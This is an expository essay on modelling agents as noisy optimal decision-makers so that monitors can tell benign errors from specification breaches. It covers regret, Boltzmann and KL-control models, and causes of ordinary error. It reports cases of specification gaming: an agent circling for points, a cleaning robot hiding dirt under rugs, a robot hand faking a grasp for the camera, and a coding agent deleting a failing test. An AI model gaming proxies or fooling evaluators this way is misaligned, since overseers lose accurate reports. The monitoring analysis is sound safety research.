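# Modelling an agent as a noisy optimal decision-maker, and what its deviations reveal

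## Optimal policies, specifications and three kinds of deviation

A noisy optimal decision-maker is a model of an agent, human or artificial, that tries to take the best available action but sometimes fails. The model predicts what the agent will usually do and how often and how badly it will err, so an observer can compare these predictions with the agent's actual behaviour. A delivery robot that takes the long way round one time in ten may be behaving as the model predicts, but one that takes it every time, or enters a room it shouldn't, is not. People who monitor automated systems want to detect the second kind of behaviour without raising an alarm at every slip, and much of the difficulty is in defining the baseline against which to measure deviations.

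*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) traces the worry behind such monitoring to 1960, when Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote about machines that people cannot easily interrupt. He warned their users to make certain that the goal they build into such a machine is "the purpose which we really desire". So an agent can pursue the intended purpose badly or the wrong purpose well, and a monitor that confuses the two will penalise poor execution and miss wrong goals that are pursued competently.

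### The decision process

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, which describe the situation; a set of actions; a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts; and a reward, a number that scores each step. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, illustrates it with a mobile robot approaching a docking station. The state is the robot's distance from the dock and its velocity, and the action is an acceleration command. The reward is a penalty that grows with distance, speed and the size of the command. Small random disturbances push the robot off course at every step.

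A state is Markov if it contains everything from the past that helps predict the future. A raw sensor reading often isn't Markov. For example, one photograph of the docking robot shows its position but not its velocity, so an observer will predict its motion badly from the photograph alone.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An action's value, or Q-value, is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows a given policy afterwards. An optimal policy achieves the highest expected total reward under a stated objective. Q(s, a) denotes the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, and V(s) denotes the largest such value in that state. Control engineers minimise cost instead of maximising reward, and they call the policy a feedback law and the negated value a cost-to-go.

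Several policies can be optimal at once. Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), notes that they must all share the same value function, even where they choose different actions. An observer who marks every difference from one particular optimal policy as an error will therefore count errors that cost nothing. It is safer to compare values. *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret* (2025) defines the suboptimality gap of an action as

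gap(s, a) = V(s) − Q(s, a),

which is zero for every optimal action and positive for the rest. Regret is the same idea over a whole run: the expected total reward of an optimal policy minus that of the agent's policy, from the same starting state.

Expected regret equals the expected sum of the gaps along a run, an identity that *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) uses in its main proof. An agent that takes a suboptimal action loses expected return equal to the gap, then enters a new state where it may lose more. Applying this recursively to the end of the run gives the identity. An observer who can compute Q can therefore identify which decisions contributed to the regret. Because Q is an expectation, the gap excludes luck. A robot that picks the best acceleration has a gap of zero even if it then gets knocked sideways.

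### How a policy becomes a random process

Put a policy into an environment and the pair generates trajectories, sequences of states and actions. The probability of any one trajectory is a product of alternating factors:

P(trajectory) = p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Here p(s₀) is the probability of the starting state, π(a | s) is the policy, and p(s′ | s, a) is the transition rule. With continuous states and actions, the product is a density. The same policy and starting state can produce different trajectories, and the formula gives their distribution.

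A robot at a junction turns left with probability 0.8. A left turn brings it to the loading bay with probability 0.9, because a wheel sometimes slips, and a right turn never does. The robot therefore reaches the bay with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and misses it in 28% of runs. An observer who records only arrivals can't tell why it misses, but one who also records the turns can attribute 20 percentage points to right turns and 8 to slipping.

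The product form also makes it easier to compare two hypotheses about which policy produced a recorded run, as monitors often do. If the environment is the same under both hypotheses, the transition factors cancel from the ratio of the two probabilities, leaving only the π factors. The observer therefore needs no model of the slipping wheel for this comparison, provided that the record contains the states and the actions.

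The slipping wheel is randomness in the environment, and the 0.8 is randomness in the agent's own choice. A third source of uncertainty is that the observer usually doesn't know the number is 0.8. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) uses the standard terms aleatoric uncertainty, for chance in the system itself, and epistemic uncertainty, for ignorance that more data can reduce. A thousand recorded turns will pin the 0.8 down to within two or three percentage points, but the direction of the robot's next turn will still be random.

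Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, build a runtime monitor around this division. At each step, a model gives a probability distribution over what comes next, and the system draws the actual next state from a distribution that the monitor can't observe. From the accumulated forecasts and draws, the monitor computes an interval for how well the model predicts the system. The worked examples take the agent's policy as given and test the model of the environment, but the process can run over states and actions jointly, so the same method applies to forecasts of what an agent will do. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, similarly requires that a guarantee about a language model's safe outputs cover both the randomness of the outputs and the error that noisy training leaves in the model's parameters.

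The noise in a model of an agent depends partly on the agent and partly on what the observer can measure. Murphy's overview describes an agent that keeps an internal state, updates it from its own observations and acts on it, while a learning algorithm may slowly change the policy. Such an agent can be deterministic and still look random from outside. For example, if the robot at the junction turns right whenever its battery is low, an observer who cannot read the battery level will record turns that look much like flips of a biased coin.

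### Three baselines

A deviation is a difference between an agent's observed behaviour and a stated baseline, which can be the optimum, a reference policy or the specification. An agent can deviate from any one of these while staying close to the other two.

Deviation from the optimum is the gap or the regret, and it measures skill at a stated objective. To calculate it, one has to know the optimum. A computer can find the optimum for a small grid, but for continuous robot states exact solution is usually impractical, as Lee says. If the optimum is unknown, an estimate of regret is only as good as whatever replaces it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising machine behaviour, describes a training method called PAIRED, whose designers wanted to use regret as a signal. They had no optimal agent to compare with, so they used a second learning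 agent and took the difference between the two scores. When they tried the method on a simulated robot, the program that set the tasks applied stronger forces to one agent than to the other. The measured "regret" grew for reasons that had little to do with either agent's skill.

A reference policy is the monitor's probabilistic prediction of how a competent agent that follows the specification acts. Deviation from it is surprise, meaning that the agent did something the policy gave a low probability. A monitor can measure surprise without solving for the optimum, which is a large practical advantage, but surprise is a poor guide to error when the agent knows more than the people who built the reference. In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, a shoulder hit on the fifth line. Go teachers tell players to make that kind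 of move only on the third or fourth line, and some players watching thought the operator had misplaced the stone. The move was legal and helped AlphaGo win the game. It would have looked like a serious anomaly when measured against a reference policy learned from human games, because of a fault in that reference.

Poker is a cruder example. Brown, who led the team behind the program Libratus, recalled that humans facing a 100-dollar pot would bet perhaps 25 to 150 dollars, while the program sometimes bet around 10,000. Those bets were legal, and the program beat top professionals.

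The specification states what the agent should and should not do. In formal verification, as in the problem Henzinger and colleagues set up, it can be a logical formula, written separately from the model of the system, that each run either satisfies or violates. Most specifications are looser. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, any human player understands that the goal is to finish ahead of the other boats. Researchers trained an agent on the in-game score instead, and as Dharna and colleagues recount, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, but scored on average 20% more than human players. In a 2021 competition on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters, which earned points but brought them no closer to the amulet that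 players are meant to retrieve.

These agents were good at the objective they had. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes the true objective, which captures what developers want, from the proxy reward, which training uses. Optimizing the proxy can go wrong wherever the two rank a pair of outputs differently. The problem also occurs in deployment, where *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tests whether language models exploit flaws in their task descriptions. It uses eight settings, five of which involve no coding.

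A breach of the specification may also leave a record that looks normal. In an experiment on learning from human judgments, people watched video clips of a robot hand and judged which came closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. A monitor that compared those clips with clips of real grasps could have found nothing unusual. Adding visual cues for depth fixed the problem by improving the observations, without any change to the statistics.

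### Optimal or not, permitted or not

An agent can be skilled or unskilled, and its behaviour can be permitted or forbidden. A small simulated world can show all four combinations. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, puts a cleaning robot on a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a disposal bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin, one load at a time, or cover it with a rug. A simple sensor counts the cells that don't register as dirty, up to 24.

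Osei first wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered all the dirt with rugs scored 24.0 on the sensor and delivered nothing. The honest policy scored 23.9 and delivered an average of 3.6 loads. The sensor scores are nearly equal, and carrying dirt to the bin takes more steps than covering it, so any pressure for speed favours covering. Osei then trained a neural network on the sensor signal alone. It covered two cells, delivered no dirt and scored 23. Osei trained a second network with penalties for covering dirt and for ending with an undelivered load, and with some demonstrations of honest cleaning. It also scored 23, but it used no rugs and delivered two of the four loads.

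The following classification of the cases uses "carry the dirt to the bin and never hide it" as the specification and the final sensor score as the objective.

| | Within the specification | Outside the specification |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimal for the score** | The robot carries all four loads to the bin | The robot covers all four dirty cells with rugs |
| **Not optimal for the score** | The robot avoids the rugs but takes clumsy detours and runs out of time after two deliveries | The robot covers two cells, delivers nothing and still falls short of the top score |

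A monitor that looks only for poor performance will flag the slow but honest robot and pass the one that covers everything. The bottom right cell, which is easy to forget, contains breaches that are also incompetent. A half-successful exploit doesn't show that the agent meant no harm or made an innocent slip.

The rows depend on the choice of objective, and the columns on the wording of the specification. If the objective were the number of deliveries, covering all the dirt would move from the top row to the bottom. The penalised network ended its run still holding a third load. Osei's cost signal counts this stranded load the same as a rug, but under a specification that banned only rugs, it would count as clumsiness. In every episode in this world, the rise in the sensor score equals the number of deliveries plus the number of covered or stranded loads. For the penalised network, that is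 3 = 2 + 1. An observer can therefore find exactly how far the score overstates the cleaning by counting the covered and stranded loads, which few real tasks allow.

### Three actions and their values

A smaller example is enough for working through the statistics. At each step an agent picks one of three actions:

| Action | Value | Gap | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 10 | 0 | Yes |
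| Detour | 9 | 1 | Yes |
| Restricted area | 4 | 6 | No |

The restricted area is off limits because the specification forbids entering it, not because cutting through has a low value, and it would still be off limits if cutting through were worth 12. An observer can't identify the breach from regret alone, because six detours add up to the same loss as one trip through the restricted area. To distinguish an agent that takes detours from one that trespasses, the observer needs to predict how often each action would occur. Observers commonly derive this prediction from the values with a Boltzmann policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a number called beta.

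## Choosing a model of noisy choice

The Boltzmann policy is one of several models of noisy choice. Two models can give the same probability that an agent takes the best action but very different probabilities that it does something terrible, which is what a monitor most needs to know. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the standard assumptions about an observed agent, which are that it is optimal, that it follows a Boltzmann policy, or that it maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness called causal entropy. They regard all of these as inaccurate for people. An observer still has to choose a model, and the right choice depends on where the agent's errors come from.

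### Strict optimality and uniform error

Strict optimality gives probability zero to every action with a positive gap, and so to every run that contains one. The model therefore rules out an agent that takes the direct route 999 times and the detour once. This is acceptable for a program that plays chess endgames from a complete table of solved positions, because any departure from the table is a fault. Skalse and Abate call the assumption unrealistic for people, because people make mistakes and have limited information and reasoning ability.

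The simplest model of noisy choice is the epsilon-greedy policy. The agent takes the best action with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks at random from all available actions, including the best one. Many reinforcement-learning programs explore this way during training, so the model describes them exactly. It is also a reasonable model of a robot whose radio link occasionally corrupts a command.

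However, this model ignores the size of an error. With ε set to 0.405 in the three-action example, the agent takes the direct route in 73.0% of steps, takes the detour in 13.5%, and enters the restricted area in 13.5%, although the penalty for trespassing is six times as large as for the detour. An observer who believes this model will therefore find a trespass no more surprising than a detour.

### The Boltzmann policy

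A Boltzmann policy makes costly errors rarer than cheap ones:

p(a) = exp(β Q(a)) / Σ exp(β Q(b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values, multiplied by the rationality parameter β. Adding a constant to every value therefore changes nothing, and doubling every value has the same effect as doubling β.

The three actions are worth 10, 9 and 4, and subtracting 10 from each value makes the calculation easier. At β = 1, the weights are then 1, exp(−1) = 0.368 and exp(−6) = 0.0025. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.370, gives the shares in the third row of the table.

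| Model | Direct route | Detour | Restricted area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict optimality | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.405 | 73.0% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 73.0% | 26.8% | 0.18% |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.5 | 60.4% | 36.6% | 3.0% |

The epsilon-greedy agent and the Boltzmann agent at β = 1 choose the direct route equally often, but their trespassing rates differ by a factor of about 75. The table also shows that the rare action is sensitive to β, since halving β lowers the direct route's share by less than 13 percentage points but multiplies the restricted route's share by nearly 17. In practice an observer will estimate β mostly from ordinary choices between good routes and passable ones, so the predicted rate of serious errors is an extrapolation. A locked gate would make trespassing rarer than the formula predicts, and a faulty map would make it more common.

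Why an exponential, and not some other rising curve? The usual derivation starts from entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a).

Entropy is zero for an agent that always does the same thing and ln 3, about 1.10, for one that picks uniformly among three actions. Now look for the policy that maximises expected value plus entropy divided by β:

F(p) = Σ p(a) Q(a) + H(p)/β.

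The probabilities must sum to one, so add a multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each p(a) to zero:

Q(a) − (ln p(a) + 1)/β + λ = 0.

Rearranging gives ln p(a) = β Q(a) + a constant, which is the Boltzmann policy. The second derivative, −1/(β p(a)), is negative, so this policy is a maximum. The maximum value is (1/β) ln Σ exp(β Q(a)).

At β = 1, the Boltzmann policy has an expected value of 9.72 and an entropy of 0.59, for a total of about 10.32. This is higher than the total for always taking the direct route (10 + 0 = 10) or for choosing uniformly (7.67 + 1.10 = 8.77).

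Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, distinguish two ways to read the result. An observer who knows only the agent's average performance can treat the result as the least committal guess, the distribution with the most entropy for that average. One can also treat it as a theory of the agent, which does as well as it can with limited capacity to process information. A monitor needs only the first, weaker reading, which doesn't assume that anything inside the agent computes an entropy.

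Economists call the formula the logit and also derive it by assuming that the agent misjudges values. Suppose the agent adds an independent random error to the value of each action and picks the action that looks best. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with scale 1/β, the choice frequencies match the Boltzmann formula exactly. The assumption that the errors are independent causes problems discussed later.

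### Adding a prior policy

At β = 0 the Boltzmann policy is uniform, which is an odd account of an agent that isn't thinking. A delivery driver on autopilot follows the usual route and doesn't turn at random. Ortega and Braun replace the uniform starting point with a prior policy p₀, the agent's behaviour before it weighs up the present case, and charge the agent for moving away from it. The charge is a KL divergence:

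KL(p‖p₀) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a)/p₀(a)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p‖q) is the average log-likelihood ratio per observation when p is true, and it determines how fast an observer can tell the two distributions apart. For the Boltzmann policies at β = 1 and β = 0.5, it is about 0.05 per decision, so after 100 decisions by the β = 1 agent the expected log-likelihood ratio is about 5.

The agent now maximises Σ p(a) Q(a) − KL(p‖p₀)/β, and the same calculation as before gives

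p(a) = p₀(a) exp(β Q(a)) / Σ p₀(b) exp(β Q(b)).

As β grows, the agent settles on the best action, and as β falls to zero, it returns to its habits. Ortega and Braun also allow a negative β, for an agent that seeks out the worst action. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) notes that the formula reduces to the ordinary logit when the prior is uniform.

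A habit can outweigh a small difference in value. Suppose the agent's prior puts 90% on the detour and 5% on each of the other actions. At β = 1 it takes the detour in 86.9% of steps, the direct route in 13.1% and the restricted area in 0.03%. An observer who assumes a uniform prior will conclude that the agent values the detour more, when it is only more used to that route.

Ortega and Braun derive the KL cost from axioms. They suppose that the cost of moving from one state of information to another depends only on a conditional probability, that the costs of successive moves add up, and that less probable moves have higher costs. The cost must then be proportional to the negative logarithm of the probability, with 1/β as the constant of proportionality. They illustrate why such costs matter with an antelope that has to pick a direction of flight and would be eaten before it had considered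 every path. The argument doesn't establish that any given agent incurs this cost.

Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, carries the KL charge over to long sequences of decisions. The agent doesn't pick from a list of actions. It sets the probabilities of the next state directly, and it pays the KL divergence between those probabilities and the passive dynamics p, meaning what the system would do if left alone. There is also a cost q(x) for being in state x. If v(x) is the lowest expected cost still to come from x, the best choice is

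u(x′ | x) ∝ p(x′ | x) exp(−v(x′)).

Here the passive dynamics play the part of the prior. With the substitution z(x) = exp(−v(x)), the equation for the optimum becomes

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x′ | x) z(x′).

This is linear in z, so a computer can solve it with ordinary matrix methods and needn't search over actions.

Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, gives a coin toss as the smallest example. Heads has a cost of 1, tails has a cost of 0, and the coin is fair until the agent biases it. The optimal agent lets heads come up 27% of the time. Ruling out heads altogether would have a KL cost of ln 2, or 0.69, whereas the optimal bias has a total cost of only 0.38. Randomness is therefore part of the optimum, and an observer who counts each head as a lapse is measuring deviations from the wrong baseline.

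The linear equation lets a monitor compute reference policies with less computation. Todorov tested it on a machine-repair problem with 100 levels of wear and 50 time steps, first approximating the standard problem with one that the linear equation can solve. The resulting policy performed 0.9% worse than the true optimum, while a random policy performed 64% worse. On a map of 190,914 internet routers, the method found shortest paths about five times faster than dynamic programming, the standard step-by-step technique.

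### Errors that the agent expects to make

A Boltzmann policy usually takes its values from the optimal Q-function, so it describes an agent that may err now but expects to act perfectly from the next step onwards. In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cundy and Filan (2018) also describe a self-consistent version, in which Q is the value of an action given that the agent's later choices will be just as noisy. They mention that more than one policy can satisfy this condition, though they had no trouble with it in practice.

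Maximum causal entropy is another way to take later noise into account. Skalse and Abate credit this model to Ziebart's work of 2010. The agent maximises the sum of its discounted rewards plus, at every step, the entropy of its policy divided by β. The solution is a Boltzmann policy over "soft" values:

Q_soft(s, a) = E[ r + γ V_soft(s′) ], with V_soft(s) = (1/β) ln Σ exp(β Q_soft(s, a)).

E is the expectation over the next state s′, r is the reward, and γ is the discount factor, a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. For a single decision with nothing after it, the model is the same as the Boltzmann policy.

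Skalse and Abate defend it with the example of a traveller choosing between two train routes. One is direct, and the other is slightly faster, but only if the traveller makes every connection. A traveller who sometimes slips up may sensibly prefer the direct train, even though one who never slips up would not.

A traveller's choice between two routes shows how far the models differ. The direct train is worth 9.8 whatever the traveller does on board. The faster route is worth 10 if the traveller chooses the right platform at the interchange and 8 otherwise. β is 1 and there is no discounting. A Boltzmann policy on optimal values compares 9.8 with 10 and predicts the direct train in 45% of trips. In the self-consistent version, the traveller expects to choose the wrong platform 12% of the time, which lowers the value of the faster route to 9.76 and raises the prediction to 51%. Maximum causal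 entropy predicts 59% if the direct train also involves a choice between two equally good actions, such as reading and sleeping. That choice adds ln 2 = 0.69 to the direct train's 9.8, while the choice of platform adds only 0.13 to the faster route's 10.

The bonus adds value to situations where mistakes do little harm, but it depends on how the modeller lists the actions. If the modeller lists one action on the direct train, "stay seated", instead of two, the bonus vanishes and the prediction falls from 59% to 42%, even though the trains are the same.

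The word "causal" means that the agent can randomise only its own actions, not the outcomes of chance events. Weighting every possible trajectory by the exponential of its reward, and reading off the agent's actions from the result, wrongly treats the agent as able to influence those outcomes too. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) explains that maximum-entropy control is equivalent to exact inference of this kind when the environment is deterministic, but only to variational inference, an approximate form, when it is random. The difference in predictions can be large. Suppose an agent must choose between a sure reward of 6 and a coin flip that gives 10 or 0. At β = 1, weighting whole trajectories predicts that it will take the sure reward only 3.5% of the time, because the trajectory with a reward of 10 dominates the sum. The causal version values the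 coin flip at its mean of 5 and predicts that the agent will take the sure reward 73% of the time.

### A hundred ways into the restricted area

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces the Boltzmann policy back to an axiom of choice proposed by the psychologist Duncan Luce. Under the axiom, each option has a positive weight, and the probability of choosing it is its weight divided by the total. The ratio between two options' probabilities therefore never depends on what else is available, a property known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Boltzmann policy has this property, contrary to Cundy and Filan's description, and having it is the policy's defect.

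Suppose the restricted area has a hundred doors side by side, and the modeller enters each as a separate action worth 4. At β = 1 each door has a weight of about 0.0025, as the single entrance did, so together they have 0.248. The total weight rises from 1.370 to 1.616, and the predicted share of trespassing rises from 0.18% to about 15%, although the agent is no more careless than before. A monitor built on this model would predict a trespass roughly every seventh step, so an agent that trespassed in one step out of ten would look unusually well behaved.

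The problem is that the misjudgement derivation treats the agent's errors about the hundred doors as independent, so the agent has a hundred separate chances to overrate one. In fact, an agent that misjudges one door will probably misjudge its neighbour in the same way.

In a small test by Bobu and colleagues, people didn't behave as the axiom requires. Participants saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and were asked for a route to the goal. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% chose the left. Other participants saw two more routes on the right, each as short as the first. Based on the first group's preferences, the Boltzmann model predicted that the left share would drop to 23%, but it was 41%. Bobu and colleagues' own model, which treats the right-hand routes as near-duplicates, predicted no change from 47.5%. The statistical test rejected the Boltzmann prediction but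 not theirs. With only 37 people in the second group, though, the extra routes could still have a real effect that is smaller than the Boltzmann model predicted.

One remedy is to group the options. Bobu and colleagues describe the attribute rule of Gul and co-workers, in which a person first picks an attribute and then an option that has it. Under this rule, the agent first chooses among the direct route, the detour and the restricted area, and picks a door only if it chooses the restricted area. The total probability of trespassing returns to 0.18%. A prior policy gives the same total if it assigns a third of its probability to each of the three kinds of action and divides the restricted area's third among the hundred doors.

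Grouping needs clear categories, which routes through open space don't supply. The model from *LESS is More* therefore divides the exponentiated reward of each trajectory by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′).

Here ξ is a trajectory, R is its reward, and s is a similarity score that decreases with the distance between the features of two trajectories. For a continuum of trajectories, the sum becomes an integral. A hundred identical routes together get the same weight as one such route would alone. The modeller has to decide which features count and how quickly similarity decreases with distance. If it decreases too slowly, the model treats all trajectories as similar.

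Cundy and Filan instead change the agent's options, so that it makes a Boltzmann choice among ready-made plans as well as single actions. Someone crossing a city, for example, picks from familiar methods such as walking or taking a taxi, and doesn't compare every possible path. They may not think of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which might be faster. This model predicted the goals of people playing Wikispeedia, a game of navigating between Wikipedia articles, better than a model with single actions alone.

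However, grouping isn't always right. If a robot trespasses because it drifts sideways and falls through whatever opening it meets, a hundred open doors are more dangerous than one. Duplicates should share a single weight when the error lies in the agent's judgement, but count separately when the error is a physical slip, because each opening is another chance for a slip to do harm.

### Continuous control with Gaussian noise

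Modelling a drifting robot requires actions and states that vary continuously, and the Boltzmann policy extends directly to this case. Suppose the gap grows with the square of the error, so that the value of a command u is k(u − u*)²/2 lower than that of the best command u*. The Boltzmann policy is then a normal distribution centred on u*, with variance 1/(βk). Gaussian noise around the best command is therefore a special case of noisy choice, in which the agent is more precise when k is larger and errors reduce value more.

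Alternatively, the agent may choose its command exactly while the world shakes it. Control theorists write this as a diffusion,

dx = b(x, t) dt + σ dW,

where b is the drift, the direction and speed that the controller aims for, and dW is a stream of small independent Gaussian shocks whose size σ sets. Kappen (2008), in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, studies an agent that adds a control to the drift and pays for it in proportion to its square. The noise variance multiplied by the price of control plays the part of a temperature, which corresponds to 1/β.

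Noise can change which action is best, as well as how accurately the agent carries it out. Kappen's example is a particle that moves steadily towards a wall with narrow slits at +1 and −1, while noise pushes it sideways. Without noise, the best controller heads for the nearer slit at once. With noise of unit variance, it steers towards the middle and picks a slit only when the wall is about one time unit away, because the noise may carry the particle to either slit without any steering. When the particle is at 0.2 and two time units from the wall, the noise-free solution pushes it outwards at 0.4, while the correct solution pushes it inwards at 0.05. A monitor that used the noise-free solution as its optimum would therefore mistake optimal steering for indecision.

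To compare two hypotheses about such an agent, the observer needs the KL divergence between two diffusions. Girsanov's theorem supplies it. If both processes start from the same state and have the same noise but different drifts b₁ and b₂, then over a time T

KL(P₁‖P₂) = E₁ [ ∫₀ᵀ |b₁ − b₂|² / (2σ²) dt ],

where E₁ is the average over runs of the first process. In words, it is the expected integral of half the squared drift difference, divided by the noise variance per unit of time.

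Cutting time into short steps of length h makes the formula plausible, and both Todorov and *Deep Value Model Predictive Control* (2019) take this approach. Over one step, the change in position is Gaussian with variance σ²h under either drift, and the two means differ by h|b₁ − b₂|. The KL divergence between Gaussians of equal variance is the squared difference in means divided by twice the variance, which here is h|b₁ − b₂|²/(2σ²). Adding up the steps and letting h go to zero gives the integral.

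For the docking robot, suppose two candidate controllers differ in their intended velocity by 0.1 metres per second, and the noise variance σ² is 0.04 square metres per second. The expected log-likelihood ratio grows by 0.01/0.08 = 0.125 per second, so after 40 seconds it is 5, equivalent to odds of about 150 to 1. Halving σ cuts the time to 10 seconds, so a less noisy agent is much easier to check. Gess and Müller (2026) point out in *The Advective Fisher–Rao Geometry of Deterministic Measure Transport* that in the limit of no noise, the two distributions over paths typically stop overlapping, so the divergence between them is no longer finite.

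As *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (2026) sets out, the formula requires the noise coefficients to be identical and the drift difference to satisfy Novikov's condition, a moment bound that stops the difference from growing too large. An observer whose σ is wrong by some factor will misjudge the strength of the evidence by the square of that factor.

Kappen's squared control cost and Todorov's KL cost lead to similar mathematics because, by Girsanov's theorem, they are the same quantity for a diffusion. Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues (2026) stress this equivalence in their review, *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics*. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) had already shown that Kappen's method is a special case of KL control. Theodorou and Todorov, in *Relative Entropy and Free Energy Dualities*, derive the link with Girsanov's theorem and one inequality. The best distribution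 over paths is the uncontrolled one, reweighted by the exponential of minus the cost. This is Ortega and Braun's formula applied to whole paths instead of single actions. *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* applies the same solution to training diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step.

### Stochastic control and language models

Perrier wants stochastic control to be used in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Perrier says much of the field consists of empirical observations about particular models. A test may show that a system behaved safely under certain conditions, but it doesn't guarantee safety under others. Formal verification in symbolic logic offers guarantees, but only under fixed assumptions. Stochastic control includes noise in the model from the start and aims for good expected outcomes or for safety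 with high probability. Perrier considers this more practical for systems whose outputs are random.

Perrier illustrates the proposal with a toy model of training. The state is the vector of a language model's parameters, the control is the training update, and random batches of data add Gaussian noise. A single score, such as a measure of toxicity, is a linear function of the parameters plus more noise. Textbook methods solve this problem completely. A Kalman filter estimates the hidden parameters from the noisy scores, and a linear feedback rule keeps the score near its target.

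Perrier reports that critics reply that real language models are too complex for this. The models have billions of parameters and highly nonlinear dynamics, and the behaviours that matter most emerge from interactions that no tractable model captures. Even a sound theory might require impossible amounts of computation. Perrier answers that control theory has branches for uncertain, high-dimensional and partly hidden systems, and that engineers routinely use approximations. Model predictive control, for example, plans only a short way ahead and then replans. On this view, a rough model can still yield useful bounds on safety.

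The answer shows that the critics are wrong to equate control theory with fully specified systems. But a rough model of a language model may still be too inaccurate to bound anything, and the toy model can't settle this because it assumes the linearity that the critics deny.

The objection has less force against a monitor of behaviour than against Perrier's larger programme. An observer watching a coding agent needs to model only the probabilities of a modest number of actions, such as editing a file, asking the user a question or deleting a failing test, and not the agent's parameters. It is still hard to list those actions without spurious duplicates and to assign them values. The agent's own output probabilities can't supply those values. A language model usually picks each fragment of text by applying the Boltzmann formula to internal scores, but those scores need not equal the values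 of actions in the task. If an agent deletes the test with near certainty at every attempt, its scores are high for an action whose value under the specification is low.

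## Departures to expect from an agent that is following its specification

The models of noisy choice mostly treat an error as a random slip by an agent that knows the values of its options, but many ordinary errors repeat, lean in one direction or cluster in certain situations. A monitor that allows only for random slips will therefore raise an alarm over a robot with an outdated map. Avoiding these false alarms requires knowing the common causes of benign variation, the pattern each leaves in the data, and the patterns each can't produce. Unless these are specified in advance, "the agent was confused" can be used to explain almost anything.

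### Limited computation

An agent that can do only a limited amount of thinking will make more mistakes on harder decisions. Measuring this requires knowing the right answers, which are available for chess positions with at most six pieces because computers have solved them all by working backwards from finished games. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, compared these solutions with 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet server and 880,000 by top tournament players. They counted a move as a blunder if it gave up a forced win or a forced draw.

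The difficulty of the position predicted blunders much better than the player's rating or the time left on the clock. Even a crude measure of difficulty, the number of possible blunders, was informative. Among positions with the same number of legal moves, players generally blundered more often when more of those moves were blunders. When only one move was sound, players blundered more often if they had more alternatives. This result could have been different, because a single sound move is often obvious, such as the only way to recapture a piece.

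A Boltzmann policy also makes more errors when fewer of the available moves are sound. Suppose that every sound move is worth 1, every blunder is worth 0, and β is 3. With nine sound moves and one blunder, the agent blunders 0.55% of the time. With one sound move and nine blunders, it blunders 31% of the time. The agent is no more careless in the second position, yet its error rate is more than 50 times as high. The raw error rate will therefore jump whenever someone gives the agent a harder batch of work, so a monitor should compare decisions of similar difficulty.

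Limited computation doesn't explain why an agent would do the hard parts of a task well and fail at an easy one. If a coding agent repairs a subtle timing bug and then doesn't run the tests, the monitor should look for another cause.

### False beliefs

An action can be a mistake and still be sensible given what the agent believes. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, note that human intuitions about moving objects tend to underestimate inertia, so a driver may skid on an icy road while doing what seems right. In their model, the agent follows the maximum causal entropy policy but computes its values with a believed transition rule instead of the true one.

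The robot from the earlier example chooses among a direct route worth 10, a detour worth 9 and a restricted area worth 4. If its map wrongly shows an obstruction on the direct route, so that it believes this route is worth only 3, it will take the detour 99.1% of the time at β = 1. Noise alone could not produce this, because a Boltzmann policy based on the true values never chooses the detour more often than the better direct route. The false belief also raises the rate of trespassing from 0.18% to 0.67%, since the restricted area now looks like the second-best option.

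An observer can try to infer the agent's beliefs from its behaviour. Reddy and colleagues watch the agent perform tasks with known rewards, then search for the believed transition rule that makes its actions most likely. Using a single task can give badly wrong results, because a belief that every action leads straight to the goal would explain any behaviour. They therefore use several tasks and require one set of beliefs to explain them all. They also try limiting the agent's beliefs to outcomes that some real action could bring about.

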